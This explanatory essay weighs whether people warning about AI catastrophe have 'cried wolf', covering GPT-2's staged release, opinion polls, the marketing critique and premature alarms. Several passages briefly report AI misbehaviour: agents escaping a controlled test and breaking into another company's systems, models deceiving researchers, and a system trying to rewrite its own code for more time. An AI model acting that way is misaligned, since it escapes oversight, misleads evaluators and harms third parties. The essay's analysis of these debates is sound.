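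These assessments have weaknesses too. Only a handful of countries carry them out, and The Conversation has to urge governments to include global catastrophes in them. A numerical rating may also be just a guess when the event has never happened. A table of thirty threats is unlikely to get as much attention as a clock set at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin could combine some of the clock's prominence with some of the assessments' detail by keeping the single hand and publishing beside it whether the board thinks each danger has grown or shrunk since last year. This would require no probabilities and would let readers see whether AI had pushed the hand forward.

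## Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

Critics accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf, and unlike the Doomsday Clock's settings, some of those warnings are specific enough to check. The accusation has four premises:

1. People who warn about AI predicted specific harms.
2. Those harms did not come.
3. Audiences now discount the warnings.
4. Audiences are right to discount them.

People who use the phrase today usually mean only that an alarm turned out to be false, not that anyone lied.

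### The search for a prediction that failed

At a New York Times conference, the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. A writer who shares the advocates' worries then looked for predictions that had failed. None of the published accusations the writer collected cited one. Three prominent warnings from 2023 also gave no date for disaster: an open letter asking for a six-month pause, a statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, and an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter, and nobody sent a prediction that was both specific and already false.

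The search was not thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly sympathised with the warners, so people who knew of good examples may never have seen it. The search also covered only specific predictions, so anyone who deliberately kept their warnings vague could not be found to have cried wolf. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster, and the writer admitted that people may reasonably be suspicious of a warning that its author can postpone forever.

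The writer conceded two other points to the critics. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed outside audits and strict security rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations. That is a hundredth of the European Union's limit, and the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach it in under three hours. Companies had already released models above 10^23 operations, apparently without disaster. The second point concerned StopAI, a protest group that someone accused of having once claimed that any model above 10^23 operations could cause extinction. The writer couldn't verify this but found it believable, and called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf.

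The writer insisted that proposing a rule isn't the same as predicting a disaster. This is right, because a precaution can be worth taking against a danger that will probably never come. But anyone who proposes a burdensome rule implies that the danger is likely enough to justify the burden. If the models turn out to be harmless, that counts a little against their judgement.

Some critics cite other people's false alarms. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, said at the same conference that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. The writer found Victorian doctors who thought rail travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers angry about deaths from overhead wires, but nobody credible who expected either to end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, fearing it would create a black hole. Physicists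 agreed he was wrong, whereas AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) writes that technology executives warned of mass unemployment, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "none of that has come to pass." His list of failed predictions mixes warnings with sales talk, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. It also leaves out an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems. That was a loss of control, though a small one compared with what people who warn about AI fear most.

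It is too early to judge some predictions. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction could come true as late as 2043. The writer who ran the search accepted a shorter deadline, saying the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

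The accusation of crying wolf fails as a general claim about people who warn of an AI catastrophe, because it depends on failed predictions and hardly any of them have made one. But this is only slightly to their credit, since many of them predicted nothing that could have failed by now.

### GPT-2

The hardest case for people who warn about AI is GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained to continue text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced in February that the company would withhold the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The applications it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that other researchers could reproduce the model.

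The press was less tentative. The next day, the Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain the words "too dangerous", but the company bears some of the blame for the headlines. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before publication while refusing access to academics. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also objected that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without any rigorous assessment of how likely they were.

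OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. More parameters usually make a model more capable. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text produced by three of the versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | – |
| May | About 350 million | 6.07 |
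| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

When OpenAI released the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had caught them doing it. Software could detect the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI considered this too unreliable to use on its own.

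The lack of misuse probably isn't a case of the prevention paradox, in which a warning looks false because the precautions worked. OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and the version it released that month was almost as convincing as the one it still withheld. Withholding the model may even have done some harm. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, as saying that such models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so secrecy mainly slowed the defenders.

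This looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though a tentative one, since OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see every misuse. It looks much better as a warning about where the technology was heading. In the phishing study that Jackson and colleagues cite, automated messages later fooled as many people as messages written by human experts. Even critics of today's extinction warnings complain that AI fills the internet with junk and disinformation.

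Many people remember the headline. When OpenAI released the full model, the headline in The Verge again attributed the stronger claim to OpenAI. Slashdot reproduced it as *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*. People who express doubt when they give a warning can still lose credibility over a stronger claim that someone else attributes to them.

### Do people still listen?

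In 2023 a researcher worried in a forum post that the campaign to raise awareness of extinction risk from AI had succeeded too early. Politicians and famous scientists had put their reputations behind it. The researcher feared that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, people would remember the concern as silly, and leaders would be harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the concern would look more reasonable with time. Another expected people to enjoy AI's benefits and conclude that the "doomers" had been wrong.

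Polls are the best available evidence on who was right. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024.

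| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% in November–December |
| 2025 | 50% | – |
| 2026 | 52% | – |

General concern jumped in 2023 and stayed high. Fear of extinction fell by 10 points in about twenty months, which is too much to be chance and is roughly what the forum post predicted. But YouGov found that it rose again during 2025, although no AI catastrophe had restored the warners' credibility. Perhaps the fear mostly follows the news, and there were fewer prominent warnings in 2024 than in the spring of 2023. The question also measures concern rather than trust. Someone can be very concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, and in another 2023 YouGov poll, AI ranked only fifth among nine possible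 causes of extinction.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that both men distinguished today's models from the ones they feared. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction right now. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, Hubinger was worried about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

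Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had endorsed slower development. Around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which President Trump rejected. People would not respond like this if everyone had stopped believing warnings about AI.

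The polls taken afterwards also show a worried public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% saw a moderate one, and nearly half wanted a pause.

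Most of this worry existed before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Later polls asked questions too different from this one for the figures to show a trend. When pollsters repeated a question, the answers barely changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be due to chance. Coxon and Hubinger got enormous attention, but there is little sign that they changed many minds.

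SmarterArticles points out that people read the warning and then went back to their chatbots. In the 2025 survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Continued chatbot use is weak evidence that people don't really believe the warnings, because one person giving up a chatbot hardly changes the risk of extinction.

The claim that audiences now discount the warnings is therefore mostly false of the American public. It could still be true of officials or investors, whom these polls didn't survey separately. The fear raised in the forum post also hasn't been fully tested, because 2028 hasn't arrived and progress since 2023 has been fast. A few years of slow progress would be a harder test.

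### How much should one failed alarm count?

The online essay that defended the shepherd's ninety-nine false alarms argues that audiences would often be wrong to discount the warnings. A warning about something terrible is worth giving even while the danger is unlikely, so most good warnings will be about things that don't happen. Treating each false alarm as a disgrace teaches people who see real risks to keep quiet. The essay also criticizes warners who hurry to deny that they ever raised an alarm about an early GPT model, because the denial accepts that a single false alarm would be shameful. By that standard, the search for failed predictions also conceded a little to the critics.

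The essay proposes judging warners by detailed track records and proper scoring, instead of denouncing anyone whose warning isn't followed by the danger. Suppose a listener thinks a warner who puts a risk at 10% is equally likely to be accurate or to be exaggerating a risk that is really 0.1%. If nothing happens, she should lower her probability that the warner is accurate only from 50% to 47%. After ten separate warnings with no event, it should be 26%, and after twenty, 11%.

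One objection is that this protects people who never stop raising alarms. A reader of the essay replied that a source whose predictions nobody can falsify should count as useless from the start. The objection is strongest when someone keeps repeating one long-range forecast. If the true risk of extinction were a steady 10% per decade, humanity would have to survive for more than 280 years before its survival became less than 5% likely, which is too long for anyone to hold the forecaster to account.

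Scoring therefore only works if warners also commit themselves to nearer events. Hubinger gave a probability and a period, which is better than most, and his deadline is about 2036, not the 2030 given in Coxon's post. He could also say what he expects AI systems to be doing in their own development by 2028. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things "could" be "out of control" by the end of 2027. This is hard to check because he didn't give a probability or define "out of control". If he did both, people could fairly count it against him if things were still under control in 2028.

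### Are the warnings advertising?

Even without a failed prediction, critics have a reason to discount the warnings, because warning of danger helps to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Investors at those prices need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. Serazio writes that if AI could do that, it could surely handle routine office work. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, because a warning has this effect whether or not the speaker means it to, and he accepts that the risks may also be real.

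Jones adds that reporters repeat round numbers such as 10% without asking for evidence, which gives the companies publicity they couldn't buy through advertising. When those companies ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to burden smaller rivals. Jones does think AI could help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he fears that constant exaggeration will make people take such dangers less seriously.

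Ball, writing in Prospect, objects that interviewers assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world, and treat outside critics as token sceptics. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many more kinds of expertise in the debate. Skill at training a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, so Ball has a sound reason to doubt that Hubinger's 10% estimate deserves special authority, though not a reason to put the risk at zero.

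The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that Coxon lost money by speaking. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. In Sobel's terms, someone who gives something up to issue a warning is less likely to be an enemy posing as a friend. This answers the charge for people who leave, but not for executives who stay, and an honest person can still be mistaken.

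One historical parallel counts against Serazio's argument. In the 1880s Thomas Edison publicised the dangers of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling, and presented his own system as safe. Warning people that your own product may kill them is an unusual way to sell it. Hubinger, however, said that the risk from present models was low and the danger lay in future ones. That reassures today's customers while suggesting to investors how powerful the next product might be, so the parallel doesn't refute Serazio's argument.

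If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they are failing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. Investors may respond differently, and comparing what they paid before and after prominent warnings would be a better test than guessing about motives. If they paid more after the warnings, that would show only that warnings are profitable, which is a reason to check them but not evidence that they are false.

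### Do they crowd out present harms?

Ball also complains that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms, such as the theft of creative work, the energy data centres use and the power of a few companies. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned.

Worries about AI's other effects grew as warnings of extinction spread, which suggests that extinction is not crowding them out. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in the year to March 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports an Associated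 Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two distinct forms of hostility to AI, with neither replacing the other.

This doesn't fully answer Stilgoe, who was writing about regulation. Even if the public can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a parliament has limited time to pass laws on them. To test his claim, someone would have to compare how legislators spent their time before and after the warnings, and check whether bills on copyright or privacy stalled. Some measures address both kinds of risk, such as an outside audit that looks for bias in a model as well as dangerous abilities.

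### Alarms that come too early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, worry that small early incidents will teach people not to care. In the book's online supplement, they call this problem "the Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too soon and others rightly dismiss it, so nobody wants to hear about the same concern again when better technology makes it serious.

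The counting listener shows how this could happen. Suppose she has heard twenty alarms about AI systems that deceived their testers, all involving models too weak to do any damage. She now expects about 1 in 22 such alarms (4.5%) to matter, and she responds only when the chance is above 10%. If the true figure for the next generation of models is 30%, she will ignore a warning that she should act on. She judged all twenty earlier alarms correctly, but she mistakenly treats the new model like the old ones.

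Yudkowsky and Soares say the world did nothing after OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived researchers, or after a system from Sakana AI tried to rewrite its own code to get more time for a task. The reaction was much stronger when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Coxon called such events "warning shots" that made it easier to imagine American laboratories agreeing to slow down. So early alarms don't always dull concern. But the Hugging Face attack, unlike the earlier incidents, had a real victim, and alarms may dull concern only when nobody is hurt.

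The Lemoine effect gives people who warn about AI a reason to describe minor incidents as minor, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that people should wait for an unmistakable sign before raising the alarm. They think such a sign may never come, or may come too late, and that governments should act on ordinary warnings now. Copple gave military leaders much the same advice.
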